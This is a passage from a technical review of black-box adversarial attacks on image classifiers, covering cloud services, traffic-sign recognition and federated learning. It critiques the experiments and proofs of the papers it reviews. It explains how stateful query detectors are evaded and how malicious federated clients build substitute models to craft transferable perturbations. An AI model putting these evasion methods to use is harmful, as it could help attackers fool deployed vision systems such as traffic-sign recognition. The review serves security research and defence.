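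Label-only attacks therefore start with an image the model already gets wrong, which may be random noise, and move it towards the original. Boundary Attack tries small random moves and keeps those that leave the label wrong. HopSkipJump, which uses its queries more systematically, first finds the boundary by repeated halving, as above. It then sends the model many slightly perturbed copies of the boundary image and averages the random perturbations, giving a plus sign to those that kept the label wrong and a minus sign to the others. The average approximates the direction that leads away from the correct class. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point nearer the original image, and repeats the process.

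Guo and colleagues point out that Boundary Attack always has a 100% success rate because it begins with a successful, though very large, perturbation. The size of the perturbation when the queries run out is therefore more informative than the success rate.

In the 2019 comparison, the label-only attack that used the fewest queries still needed about 18 times as many as SimBA. Label-only attacks have since improved. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that, on adversarially trained ImageNet models, used fewer queries than a strong earlier label-only attack and had a success rate more than six percentage points higher.

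### Attacks on cloud services

Most of these results come from models running on the researchers' own computers. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that lists the concepts it finds in an image, with a probability for each. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the original top three concepts. On 50 images, SimBA succeeded about 70% of the time within 5,000 queries, while the Low Frequency Boundary Attack succeeded 25% of the time. Google then charged $1.50 per 1,000 images, so 5,000 queries cost $7.50.

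Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) argue in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* that research papers overstate how well black-box attacks work against cloud services. *Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) gives the fullest account of their experiments and lists several mistakes in earlier tests. Some researchers added the perturbation after the image had been shrunk to the model's input size, although a real attacker has to send the full image, often without knowing that size. Some ignored JPEG compression, which can remove part of the perturbation. One attack sent pixel values below 0 or above 255, which a real service would reject.

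Rounding can erase a small step. On a 224×224 image, a single DCT step of 0.2 changes each value by less than half a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. If the original image has whole-number values, saving the altered image in an 8-bit format restores the original exactly, and the attacker learns nothing from the query. The attacker would have to take larger steps.

Wu and colleagues limited each attack to 1,000 queries and an L∞ change of 0.05, or about 13/255. Square Attack succeeded less often against the cloud service than against a local copy of the model, and needed more queries. The success rate of Bandits, which estimates the gradient from queries, fell much more. When a service shrinks an image, it discards many of the original pixels, so changes to them have no effect and make the gradient estimate less accurate.

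SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images, but it did no better on the local model, so its poor result is weak evidence about cloud services. The more likely cause is the limit of 0.05, a quarter of the step size that Guo and colleagues used, combined with the cap on queries.

Wu and colleagues attacked a service they had built themselves from standard public models and ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, not a commercial product. They also measured response times on Google Cloud Vision and a competitor, Imagga. The experiments show how image encoding and resizing affect an attack, but they do not measure how vulnerable Google's or Imagga's models are.

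Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A cloud service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer a query, so SimBA's average of 1,665 queries would take between 14 minutes and an hour for one image. Sending queries for several images at once cut the total time to about a fifth.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found in *Preprocessors Matter!* that attacks are much more effective if the attacker knows how a service crops, resizes and compresses images and adapts to that processing. The lower success rates that Wu and colleagues measured are for attacks that don't account for it, so a defender should expect an informed attacker to do better.

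### Rate limits and coarser outputs

SimBA needs 1,665 queries on average, which would take 17 days on a service that allows each account 100 queries a day. An attacker with 17 accounts could finish in one day. Rate limits increase the time or the number of accounts needed to make each adversarial image, which matters most if the attacker needs many images or needs one quickly.

A service can also round its probabilities. Suppose the model in the four-pixel example reports them to one decimal place. The change to pixel 1 lowers the probability from 73.1% to 69.0%, but both appear as 0.7, so SimBA rejects it. It rejects the change to pixel 3 for the same reason. The changes to pixels 2 and 4 bring the score to exactly zero, and the attack has no directions left to try before the label changes. With ε = 0.3, it would succeed despite the rounding.

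Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, regard truncating probabilities or adding noise to them as an easy defence against attacks that rely on exact values. Rounding leaves clean accuracy unchanged as long as the service still returns the right label. But it gives a doctor less information about how sure the model is, and label-only attacks still work. The defence mainly forces the attacker to send more queries.

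### Detecting series of similar queries

The more queries an attack makes, the easier it is to notice. When SimBA uses pixel directions, consecutive queries differ in only one or two values, and ordinary users rarely send hundreds of nearly identical pictures. Stateful detectors therefore record past queries and raise an alarm when new ones are too similar. Blacklight, one of the best known, converts pieces of each image into short codes called hashes and looks for matches in a database covering all users, so spreading the queries over several accounts does not help the attacker.

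Harmless queries can also be alike, as successive frames from a security camera are. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second test, which examines how the model's probabilities change from one query to the next within a group of similar queries. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern over time that camera frames should not show. The detector caught all the attack sequences in their tests, which included SimBA, Square Attack, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences. An earlier detector caught 97% of the attack sequences and wrongly flagged up to 42% of the harmless ones.

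Even a 6% false alarm rate could be too high in practice. If one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for every real one. An operator could use the alarms to choose cases to review, but could hardly use them to block accounts automatically.

Detectors have also done worse when other researchers tested them. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-examined three detectors whose developers had reported that no attacks succeeded, even those using OARS, which adapts an attack's queries to avoid detection.

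| Detector | Test images | Success rate at L∞ 0.05 | Highest success rate, at L∞ 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | CIFAR-10 | Over 99% | Not tested |
| QPA | ImageNet | 59.5%, or 67.5% with restarts | 96.0% |
| AdvQDet | ImageNet | 21.0%, or 39.0% with restarts | 75.5% |

Ordinary Square Attack was enough to defeat GWAD, whose developers had tested it only under an L2 limit. Against the other two detectors, QPA and AdvQDet, Ali and colleagues used stronger versions of Square Attack or a new attack designed to avoid detection. The highest success rates took 14 restarts for QPA and 21 for AdvQDet. In a restart, the attack runs again from a different random starting point after the detector has cleared its records, which it must do from time to time because storage is limited. The results at a limit of 0.05 are a fairer test than those at 0.09 (about 23/255), which is far above the usual budgets.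 At 0.05, AdvQDet still stopped most attacks.

AdvQDet's false alarms are a more serious problem for some uses. At one setting, it wrongly flagged 99.5% of "speed limit 80" signs as repeats of a different sign, and at a stricter setting it flagged 72.6%. For stop signs, which look less like other signs, the rates were 16.4% and 0.5%. When AdvQDet raises an alarm, it returns the label it gave to the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm could make a traffic-sign system report the wrong speed limit even without an attacker.

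Randomly cropping and resizing each image before classification made AdvQDet harder to beat. The attack's highest success rate fell from 75.5% to 49.0%. At a limit of 0.05, a single run succeeded on 11% of images, down from 21%, though a larger query allowance raised this to 17%.

Label-only attacks can avoid detection too. Blacklight, at its official ImageNet settings, never detected a randomised version of the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. Lee and colleagues also found a simple way to evade Blacklight. Their own detector withstood OARS, but Ali and colleagues defeated three detectors that had also withstood it, so that test alone is weak evidence of security.

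### Query defences on federated models

Nobody appears to have tested rate limits, coarser outputs or query detection as defences for a federated model. The federated models attacked in Li's thesis have none of these defences, and the thesis notes a lack of research on protecting such models from black-box attacks.

If a company trains a model by federated learning and then offers it only through its own server, the existing results should largely carry over, because the defences act on queries and answers and depend little on how the model was trained. But a client that can run its own copy of the model can query it any number of times without going through the server, and if it can read the weights, it does not need SimBA. Query defences also do little against an attacker who prepares adversarial images on a substitute model and sends only the finished ones.

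Detection also requires storing records of users' queries, which AdvQDet estimates would take about 95 GB for a million users with 100 queries each. The records are numerical summaries of the images rather than the images themselves, but storing them would still gather information about users' inputs in one place, which many organisations adopt federated learning to avoid.

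## M-SimBA against federated image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues presented M-SimBA, the modified simple black-box attack, at a workshop in 2020 to attack traffic-sign recognition in self-driving cars. They first tested it on a single centrally trained model, and in 2024 on federated models with up to 10,000 clients. Like SimBA, it uses the probabilities a model returns and does not need the model's weights.

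### How M-SimBA differs from SimBA

SimBA keeps a change to the image if it lowers the probability of the true class. M-SimBA instead looks for changes that raise the probability of the most likely wrong class, which Kumar and colleagues call the most confused class.

| Image | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | SimBA | M-SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| With change A | 65% | 18% | 17% | Keeps it | Rejects it |
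| With change B | 71% | 25% | 4% | Rejects it | Keeps it |

Change A cuts the lead of "stop" over "yield" from 50 percentage points to 47, and change B cuts it to 46. Both bring the model closer to a mistake, so each attack discards a useful change. If there are only two classes, the attacks keep the same changes, because one probability can rise only if the other falls.

M-SimBA also replaces SimBA's fixed set of perpendicular directions with random noise over the whole image:

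1. Send the original image x and note the probability of the most likely wrong class.
2. Draw a random noise pattern G, with one entry for each value in the image, and send x + νG, where ν is the step size.
3. If the probability of the most likely wrong class falls, reverse the sign of the noise.
4. If the reversed noise also fails, draw a new pattern.
5. Stop when the model's label is wrong.

The pseudocode that Kumar and colleagues published with the federated experiments doesn't make clear how successful steps combine. It always adds the noise to the original image, and after a success it keeps the same noise pattern. A program that followed it literally would send the same image forever once a pattern helped without changing the label. The working version presumably adds each new step to the already altered image.

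In that case, SimBA's bound on the total change no longer holds, because successive steps may not be perpendicular, so M-SimBA needs a separate limit, the L2 threshold µ.

### The test on one traffic-sign model

The 2020 experiment used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 kinds of sign and about 39,000 training and 12,000 test images. The target was a small neural network that took 150×150 colour images and had 96% accuracy on unperturbed ones. Kumar and colleagues compared M-SimBA with SimBA and with a transfer attack, which computed perturbations on a second network and tried them on the target.

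The success rates were published only as plots. M-SimBA succeeded in fewer iterations than SimBA. With large steps, the two reached about the same success rate, but SimBA took longer. The transfer attack did very well with small steps but was the worst of the three with large ones.

M-SimBA's speed may come from taking bigger steps. If SimBA changes one value by ε, the step has an L2 length of ε. If M-SimBA changes all 67,500 values of a traffic-sign image by about ε each, the step is roughly 260 times as long. Kumar and colleagues do not say which directions their SimBA used or how they drew the noise, so the plots don't show how much of the speed comes from the new rule and how much from longer steps.

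Whole-image noise has no obvious efficiency advantage over single-pixel steps. Suppose the loss is nearly linear around an image with d values, and its gradient is g. The mean squared change in loss from a step of length r is r²‖g‖²/d, whether the step is along a randomly chosen pixel or a random noise pattern. Noise does spread the step over many pixels, which helps under an L∞ limit.

Guo and colleagues judge black-box attacks by success rate, number of queries and size of the perturbation. The M-SimBA plots show success rates and iterations but no perturbation sizes. Kumar and colleagues also show two signs for which M-SimBA lowered the true class's probability further than the other attacks did, or spread the probability more evenly over the wrong classes. They count the even spread as an advantage, but an untargeted attack succeeds once any wrong class has the highest probability.

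### An attacker at the server

The federated study tests a defence that scrambles images with a secret key and compares it with undefended models. Kumar and colleagues place the attacker at an "honest-but-curious" server, which carries out the training correctly but may misuse what it handles. After training, the attacker alters test images stored on the server to make the global model misclassify as many as possible. The attacker can query the model but does not know its weights, design or learning algorithm, and cannot tamper with the clients, their data or their updates.

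These restrictions fit a real server less well than they fit an intruder who can only access the test images and query the model. Altering the server's test set would also distort only the accuracy measured there. To endanger a driver, an attacker would have to alter the images that the model in the car receives.

Formally, the attacker alters ρ test images, each by an L2 change of at most µ. Kumar and colleagues set the attack share, which is ρ divided by the number of test images, to 30%, 50% or 100%. They used four main datasets.

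| Dataset | Content | Images | Model | Clients | Clean accuracy, IID / non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | 39,209 | Network with four convolution layers | 3 to 25 | 96.35% / 94.98% |
| KBTS | Belgian traffic signs, 62 classes | 6,978 | Same as GTSRB | 3 to 25 | 98.30% / 97.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 60,000 | ResNet-18 | 100 | 82.14% / 81.54% |
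| EMNIST | Handwritten letters and digits, 62 classes | 671,585 | LeNet-5 | 10,000 | 89.26% / 88.34% |

The experiments used 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. In the IID setting, every client received an equal random share, and in the non-IID setting, a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 made the shares moderately uneven. Training took 200 rounds for the traffic sign dataset and 500 for the other datasets.

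### How much accuracy the undefended models lost

With every test image attacked, the impact on utility U, in percentage points, was as follows. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Dataset | Clients averaged per round | U, IID | U, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 3 of 3 | 53.25 | 59.48 |
| GTSRB | 5 of 5 | 64.25 | 64.68 |
| GTSRB | 10 of 10 | 79.35 | 73.78 |
| GTSRB | 15 of 15 | 75.25 | 75.38 |
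| GTSRB | 25 of 25 | 81.55 | 77.08 |
| KBTS | 3 of 3 | 17.70 | 20.80 |
| KBTS | 5 of 5 | 24.10 | 26.00 |
| KBTS | 10 of 10 | 27.70 | 32.20 |
| KBTS | 15 of 15 | 41.40 | 42.60 |
| KBTS | 25 of 25 | 48.40 | 46.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 of 100 | 58.53 | 57.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 of 100 | 66.07 | 61.68 |
| EMNIST | 100 of 10,000 | 58.17 | 61.85 |
| EMNIST | 500 of 10,000 | 73.71 | 70.14 |

In a smaller test on CIFAR-100, with 40 of 100 clients per round, Kumar and colleagues measured a U of 48.11. U was sometimes higher and sometimes lower with uneven data than with IID data.

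On both traffic-sign datasets, the attack did more damage when there were more clients. But the clients split a fixed number of images, so each had about 10,500 GTSRB images to train on when there were three clients and only about 1,250 when there were 25. Splitting the images among more clients may also make the model less accurate on unaltered images, and U should not include that loss as damage from the attack.

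The published figures suggest that Kumar and colleagues used the same clean accuracy to calculate U for GTSRB whatever the number of clients. They give one clean accuracy for IID data (96.35%) and one for non-IID data (94.98%), without saying how many clients each refers to. Across the three attack shares, all 15 IID values of U end in 5 and all 15 non-IID values end in 8, as they would if accuracies rounded to one decimal place were always subtracted from those two figures. On that assumption, accuracy under attack was 43.1% with three clients and 14.8% with 25. If the model with 25 clients had a clean accuracy of 90%, its U was 75.2, not 81.55.

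Another study gives reason to doubt that splitting the training makes models easier to attack. Li and colleagues trained a federated and a centralised ImageNet200 model until each reached about 55% clean accuracy, and found that the federated one withstood white-box attacks better. They did not vary the number of clients, but their result shows how much a comparison can depend on clean accuracy.

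On CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, the total number of clients stayed fixed and only the number averaged per round changed. For undefended models, U was higher in all four comparisons when the server averaged more clients. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that averaging fewer clients favours the attacker because it gives a less accurate model. A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose, which might explain the higher U, but this can't be checked without separate clean accuracies.

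### The problem with the attack share

On other datasets as well as GTSRB, accuracy sometimes fell by more than the share of images attacked. When 30% of images were attacked, accuracy fell by more than 30 points in 18 of the 29 undefended results, including some from each of the four main datasets. When 50% were attacked, it fell by more than 50 points in all ten GTSRB results.

Comparing U at different shares hints at how the scoring worked. The first two rows show the values to expect under each scoring method if the attacker picks images at random.

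| Dataset | U at 30% share, relative to full attack | U at 50% share, relative to full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if only altered images count | 100% | 100% |
| Expected if the whole test set counts | 30% | 50% |
| GTSRB | 87–98% | 91–100% |
| KBTS | 73–97% | 79–98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44–53% | 56–69% |
| EMNIST | 33–49% | 57–68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 85% |

The traffic-sign results appear to include only the altered images. The method description supports this, because the formal definition makes the size of the attacked test set depend on ρ and the pseudocode collects only altered images.

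A programming error could produce the same pattern. The pseudocode loops over ρ images in every batch, but defines ρ as the total for the whole test set. For GTSRB, 30% of the test set is about 2,350 images, while a batch held 64. Code that followed the pseudocode would therefore attack every image at every share.

Neither explanation fits CIFAR-10 or EMNIST. On both, U depends strongly on the share, but it is too high to be an average over the whole set with images picked at random. An attacker who picked only easily fooled images could get a higher U, but no more than 30 points at a 30% share, and the highest values are 32.97 for CIFAR-10 and 34.91 for EMNIST.

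An error in the published clean accuracy wouldn't make the whole-set reading plausible for GTSRB either. With three clients and IID data, that reading would require a clean accuracy of about 48%, half the published figure. On KBTS with 25 clients and IID data, U fell from 46.9 to 40.7 when the share rose from 30% to 50%, which is odd on any reading.

The experiments on different datasets may have used different scoring code. Until someone can check, the results at 30% and 50% are unsuitable for comparing datasets or for comparing M-SimBA with other attacks. Dividing the results by the share does not help, because the highest GTSRB result at 30%, a U of 79.55, would become an impossible fall of 265 points. The results at 100% avoid this problem but still depend on an uncertain clean accuracy.

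### What the missing settings leave open

Kumar and colleagues report the learning rate, the batch size and the model of graphics card, but not µ, the step size ν or the number of queries. Their code might have included these values, but in a March 2025 copy of the project's GitHub page, they only promise to add the code soon.

The published examples look much like the originals, but a few pictures do not establish µ for a whole test set. It is also unclear whether µ was the same for every dataset. GTSRB and KBTS used the same network design and input size, yet with three clients and IID data, U was 53.25 on GTSRB and 17.70 on KBTS. The Belgian signs may be harder to attack, or the attacker may have had a smaller budget for them.

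The number of queries matters just as much. The GTSRB model with three clients apparently classified 43.1% of the attacked images correctly, so the program used in the experiment, unlike the pseudocode, must have stopped before it found a successful attack on those images. They may have been hard to attack within µ, or the program may have stopped after too few queries.

Attacks with stated budgets did more damage. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran 40 steps of white-box PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. The attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero, from 85.81% for an undefended federated model and 94.26% for a centrally trained one. Xiong and colleagues computed perturbations on an attacking client's own model, with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255. These perturbations reduced the accuracy of other clients' undefended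 models to below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house-number photographs.

M-SimBA reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to about 24% when the server averaged 40 clients per round, if the published clean accuracy applies to that setting. This is a weaker result than PGD's, as expected for a query attack, which has less information. But a small µ or an early stop would also weaken the attack, and we cannot tell from the figures which was responsible.

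The missing query count also makes it hard to judge whether the attack is practical. Attacking the whole GTSRB test set would take nearly eight million queries at 1,000 per image, which an operator would almost certainly notice, but fewer than 80,000 at ten per image.

Such gaps make success rates hard to compare. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that some papers count any misclassification as a success, while others also require it to come within a query limit. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a public test suite, therefore measures how the success of attacks that use probabilities grows with the number of queries, and tests transfer attacks at eight perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.08. Running M-SimBA at several values of µ and recording its success after each query would show whether the images it failed on were robust or the attack had stopped too soon.

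## Attacks with a substitute model trained on a few clients' data

A former client still has the data it trained on, so it can train a substitute model and attack without the queries that M-SimBA needs. Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the clients' data such an attacker needs.

### How the attack works

1. The malicious clients join the training, use their real data and send honest updates.
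2. After training, they pool their data.
3. They train a substitute model on the pool in one place, as an ordinary centralised model.
4. They run PGD on the substitute.
5. They give the resulting images to the federated model.

The server can observe only the first step, in which these clients do exactly what honest clients do. Poisoning filters such as Krum check for updates that lie far from the others, so they don't detect this attack.

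In the main experiment, Li and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images IID among 100 clients, 500 each. The server averaged ten clients' updates per round. They trained ResNet50 until its clean accuracy reached 90%, and a small convolutional network common in federated research until it reached 75%. The attack used ten PGD steps and an L∞ limit of 8/255.

These are the transfer rates against the federated ResNet50.

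| Substitute | Clients whose data it used | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 of 100 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary training | 10 of 100 | 57.7% |
| Ordinary training | 20 of 100 | About 90% |
| Ordinary training | 30 of 100 | 83.9% |
| Ordinary training | All 100 | 68.9% or 71.9% |
| With augmentation and pretraining | 1 of 100 | 36% |
| With augmentation and pretraining | 2 of 100 | 48% |
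| With augmentation and pretraining | 7 to 10 of 100 | Over 80% |
| Trained federatedly | Rising towards all 100 | Up to 99% |

Augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and pretraining (starting from a network already trained on ImageNet) help most when the attacker has little data. A stronger attack also helps. With AutoAttack instead of PGD, the transfer rate passed 80% with three to five clients' data and peaked at 85%.

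With ordinary training, the rate rises and then falls as the attacker gets more clients' data, so an attacker with 20 clients' data does better than one with everybody's. Li and colleagues suggest that two effects compete. A substitute trained on very little data is inaccurate, so its decision boundaries differ from the target's. More data removes this difference, but then it matters more that the substitute was trained centrally and the target by federated learning. They tested this idea by training the substitute federatedly as well, dividing the attacker's data among simulated clients. The rate then kept rising, reaching 99% when the attacker had nearly all the data. With only a few clients' data, federated training raised the rate slightly.

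The small network was harder to attack. A substitute trained on 20 clients' data reached about 50%, and one trained on all the data reached 56.6%.

The rates for small pools need careful interpretation because the transfer rate excludes images that the substitute misclassified before the attack. A substitute trained on 500 images misclassifies many images, so the 36% for a single client is measured on a smaller and probably easier set than the rates for larger pools.

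### How many clients an attacker needs

Li and colleagues also split the data among fewer clients. With ten clients, one attacker achieved a transfer rate of over 60%, and two together achieved 90%. With 30 clients, three attackers together achieved over 70%, and five achieved 90%. The rates were roughly similar for one attacker of ten, three of 30 and ten of 100, groups that each hold 5,000 images in total, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the number of clients who supply it.

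Because CIFAR-10 has a fixed size, these experiments cannot show whether the attack depends on the number of images the attacker holds or on their share of the training set. Twenty clients of 100 hold 10,000 images, which is 20% of the data. In a phone app with a million users, 20 clients with 500 images each would also hold 10,000 images, but only 0.002% of the data. A small group could attack the app if the number of images matters, but the attacker would need 200,000 phones if the share matters. In that case, Xiong and colleagues' complaint that poisoning research assumes too many malicious clients would also apply to this attack.

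For a group of ten hospitals, the question hardly arises, since a single dishonest member already has a tenth of the data.

The IID split also favours the attacker. Every client's 500 images are a random sample of all ten classes, so even a small pool resembles the whole training set. Real clients' data are usually less evenly spread across classes, and a pool from a few clients might have no examples of some classes.

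Li and colleagues also trained substitutes on images that the federated model had not seen. Images from the same distribution gave a lower transfer rate than the clients' training data, and a substitute trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, was ineffective. They conclude that taking part in the training is crucial to the attack. However, they published these comparisons only as curves, and an attacker with a much larger collection of public photographs might make up the difference.

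### Buying labels with queries

An attacker who can query the federated model can also build a substitute by sending images to the model and training the substitute on the outputs. The substitute then learns to copy the model's decision boundaries, including its mistakes.

Li and colleagues compared this method with their own using equal amounts of data. Training on the target's outputs gave a slightly higher transfer rate than ordinary training on the clients' data. A substitute trained by federated learning, which needs no queries, had a higher transfer rate than both at every data size they tried.

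They regard the queries as a serious obstacle because labelling one client's data takes 500 queries. Labelling twenty clients' data would take 10,000. But the attacker makes these queries only once and can then attack any number of images, whereas SimBA needed an average of 1,665 queries for each image. At the price Google charged when Guo and colleagues attacked its service, 10,000 queries would cost $15. The queries are also ordinary photographs that differ from one another, so a detector that looks for series of near-identical images would find little. A limit on the number of queries per account would be a better defence.

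### An old copy of the model works better still

The attack assumes that clients cannot read the global model they help to train. Li and colleagues also tested attackers who had saved a copy of the model earlier in training. Training stopped after about 75 epochs. Perturbations computed on copies from epochs 20, 40 and 60 transferred to the final model at rates of 90.0%, 91.5% and 94.7%.

They list a white-box rate of 91.48% for comparison, which cannot be right. If the substitute and the target are the same model, every image that fools one fools the other, so the transfer rate must be 100%. They report the same 91.48% for transfer between two centrally trained models, so it may be a copying error.

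A client that can read the weights from an early stage of training can attack with that old copy as successfully as with a substitute trained on 20 clients' pooled data, and it doesn't have to train anything. The substitute attack therefore matters mainly where the software actually hides the weights.

### Why transfer falls with more clients and more averaging

Li and colleagues then varied the federated training itself, changing the number of clients who shared the data, how unevenly the classes and the images were divided, and how many clients the server averaged per round. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each with the transfer rate. This correlation ranges from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together.

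| What varied | ResNet50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Dirichlet α (higher means more even classes) | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Most classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Most classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Inequality in the amount of data per client | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Clients averaged per round, substitute trained on all the data | −0.79 | −0.83 |
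| Clients averaged per round, substitute trained on 30 clients' data | −0.71 | −0.77 |

Except in the two cases where the correlation was near zero, transfer was lower with more clients, more varied data and more averaging. The trend for averaging also appeared with three other combining rules. But a Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the results, so −0.83 could come from a fall of 30 percentage points or of three.

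Li and colleagues take this as evidence that these features make a federated model more robust. But the substitute was trained centrally in all these experiments, and each change made the target's training less like centralised training. The changes may therefore have made the target less similar to the substitute without making it harder to fool.

Their own comparison of fully trained pairs supports the second explanation. Here both models had access to all the data.

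| Substitute → target | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, small network | ImageNet200, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central → federated | 71.9% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Central → central | 91.5% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Federated → central | 97.7% | 71.8% | 86.7% |
| Federated → federated | 99.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% |

Of the targets, the federated model was the hardest to fool with a centrally trained substitute but the easiest to fool with a federated one. An attacker can choose how to train the substitute, so a defender should judge the risk by the last row. The attacker also doesn't need to know which client held which image. Li and colleagues found no significant difference when they divided the data differently for the substitute and the target, though they repeated the test only four times.

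M-SimBA's results also fit this explanation. The attack tests its changes directly on the target, so a mismatch cannot weaken it, and it did more damage when the server averaged more clients. This is only weak support, because differences in clean accuracy may have contributed.

Some of the robustness may still be real. The federated ImageNet200 model kept 13.4% accuracy under white-box PGD, against 3.7% for the equally accurate centralised one. A white-box attack uses no substitute, so a mismatched substitute can't explain that gap. On CIFAR-10, neither ResNet50 model kept more than 0.05% accuracy.

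Li and colleagues advise defenders to average more clients per round, which should hinder an attacker who trains the substitute centrally. They did not repeat the averaging experiment with a federated substitute, so they have not shown whether the advice holds against a better-prepared attacker.

### The bias–variance argument

To explain why averaging should help, Li and colleagues use a standard result about averages. Suppose n models, each trained on its own sample of data, predict a number for an adversarial input, and we average their predictions. The expected squared error is

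bias² + variance / n

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all the models that training could have produced. The variance measures how much individual models scatter around that average. If the squared bias is 0.30 and the variance is 0.20, one model has an expected error of 0.50 and an average of ten models has 0.32. Averaging more models cannot bring the error below 0.30, because mistakes shared by all the models do not cancel.

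The division by n requires the models' errors to be independent, and in the proof each model "is trained independently". Clients' models in federated learning do not meet this condition, because they all start each round from the same global model and carry over what it learned in earlier rounds, including its weaknesses.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derived a version that allows for related models:

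bias² + variance / n + ((n − 1) / n) × covariance + a term for the distance between the models' weights

The covariance measures how far two models err in the same direction on the same input. It is zero for independent models and equal to the variance for identical ones. With a covariance of 0.15 in the example above, and leaving out the last term, ten models have an expected error of 0.455 instead of 0.32, so most of the benefit of combining them is lost. An unlimited number of models would only lower the error to 0.45.

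The last term accounts for the difference between averaging weights and averaging predictions. Li and colleagues prove their result for averaged predictions, but FedAvg averages weights. Ramé and colleagues show that the two give nearly the same output when the models' weights are close together, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between them. A shared starting point keeps the weights close, which improves the approximation, but it also makes the models' errors more alike. The simple formula needs both close weights and dissimilar errors, which federated clients can't easily have together.

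Ramé and colleagues studied images that differ from the training data, such as sketches of familiar objects, not adversarial inputs. The algebra is the same for any fixed set of inputs, so it applies to transferred images, which the attacker computes without the target model. It does not apply to white-box attacks, where the inputs change with the model under attack.

A second theorem in the study by Li and colleagues concerns the direction of the perturbation. It gives a lower bound on the ratio of the loss increase from a transferred perturbation to that from a white-box one. The bound is smaller for federated training and for more varied data, and Li and colleagues infer that transfer is lower in these cases. But a smaller lower bound doesn't imply a smaller ratio. The ratio could be 90% both when the bound is 60% and when it is 40%.

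A more basic problem with the theorem is that its lower bound eventually exceeds 1, while the ratio is the cosine of the angle between two gradients and so cannot. This happens for any optimal weights other than zero, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The experiments are better evidence than either theorem.

### A bound based on clients' class distributions

Xiong and colleagues (2026) study data differences between the attacker and the victim. The attacker is a client that computes perturbations on its own federated model, as in the attacks that Kim and colleagues study, and the victim is another client with a different mix of classes. Training follows FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds (μ/2)‖w − wᵗ‖² to each client's loss, which penalises moving the client's weights w far from the global weights wᵗ it received.

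They measure transfer by the gap between the two clients' losses on the same adversarial image, and they want an upper bound on that gap. The argument has three steps.

First, they assume that the loss changes by at most ι per unit change in the weights. The gap in loss between the two models is then at most ι‖w_A − w_V‖, where w_A and w_V are the attacker's and the victim's weights.

Second, both clients start the round from the same global model, so any distance between their models must arise during local training. Each client's gradient is a weighted average over classes, Σ_c p(c) · g_c(w), where p(c) is the share of class c in its data and g_c(w) is the average gradient for images of that class.

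Third, if the two clients had the same weights w, their gradients would differ by

Σ_c (p_V(c) − p_A(c)) · g_c(w)

Xiong and colleagues shorten the class gradient g_c(w) to G(w), dropping the c, and then mistakenly move it outside the sum as if it were the same for every class. The remaining sum, Σ_c (p_V(c) − p_A(c)), is always zero because each client's class shares add up to 1.

Suppose the attacker's data is 70% cats and 30% dogs, and the victim's is 20% cats and 80% dogs. The differences, −0.5 and +0.5, sum to zero. Taken literally, the derivation would prove that the two models never diverge, even if one client had only cats and the other only dogs.

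A much earlier paper, *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018), has the correct form. It bounds the distance between federated and centralised weights with nearly the same argument, but keeps a separate gradient for each class and replaces each one by the largest, G_max, only after taking absolute values. This leaves G_max · Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)| for two class distributions p and q. The sum is 1.0 for the cats and dogs, 0 for identical distributions and 2 for clients with no class in common.

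With this correction, the bound becomes

loss gap ≤ ι · η · Σ_c |p_V(c) − p_A(c)| · Σ_l bˡ · G_max

Here η is the learning rate, l runs over the local training steps, and b is the factor by which an existing distance between the models can grow in one step. Xiong and colleagues very likely intended this, since their experiments measure the absolute differences. Their printed theorem has another error, a plus sign before the last sum where their derivation multiplies. With the first part equal to zero, the printed bound does not depend on the clients' data.

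The corrected bound supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. If two clients have nearly the same class mix, their losses must be close, but if the mixes are very different, the losses may differ but don't have to. The bound also assumes that images of the same class look alike, on average, across clients. Two hospitals could see the same diseases in the same proportions and still have quite different images because their scanners differ. When b is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of local steps, so its numerical value is probably far too high to be useful.

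### What the measurements found

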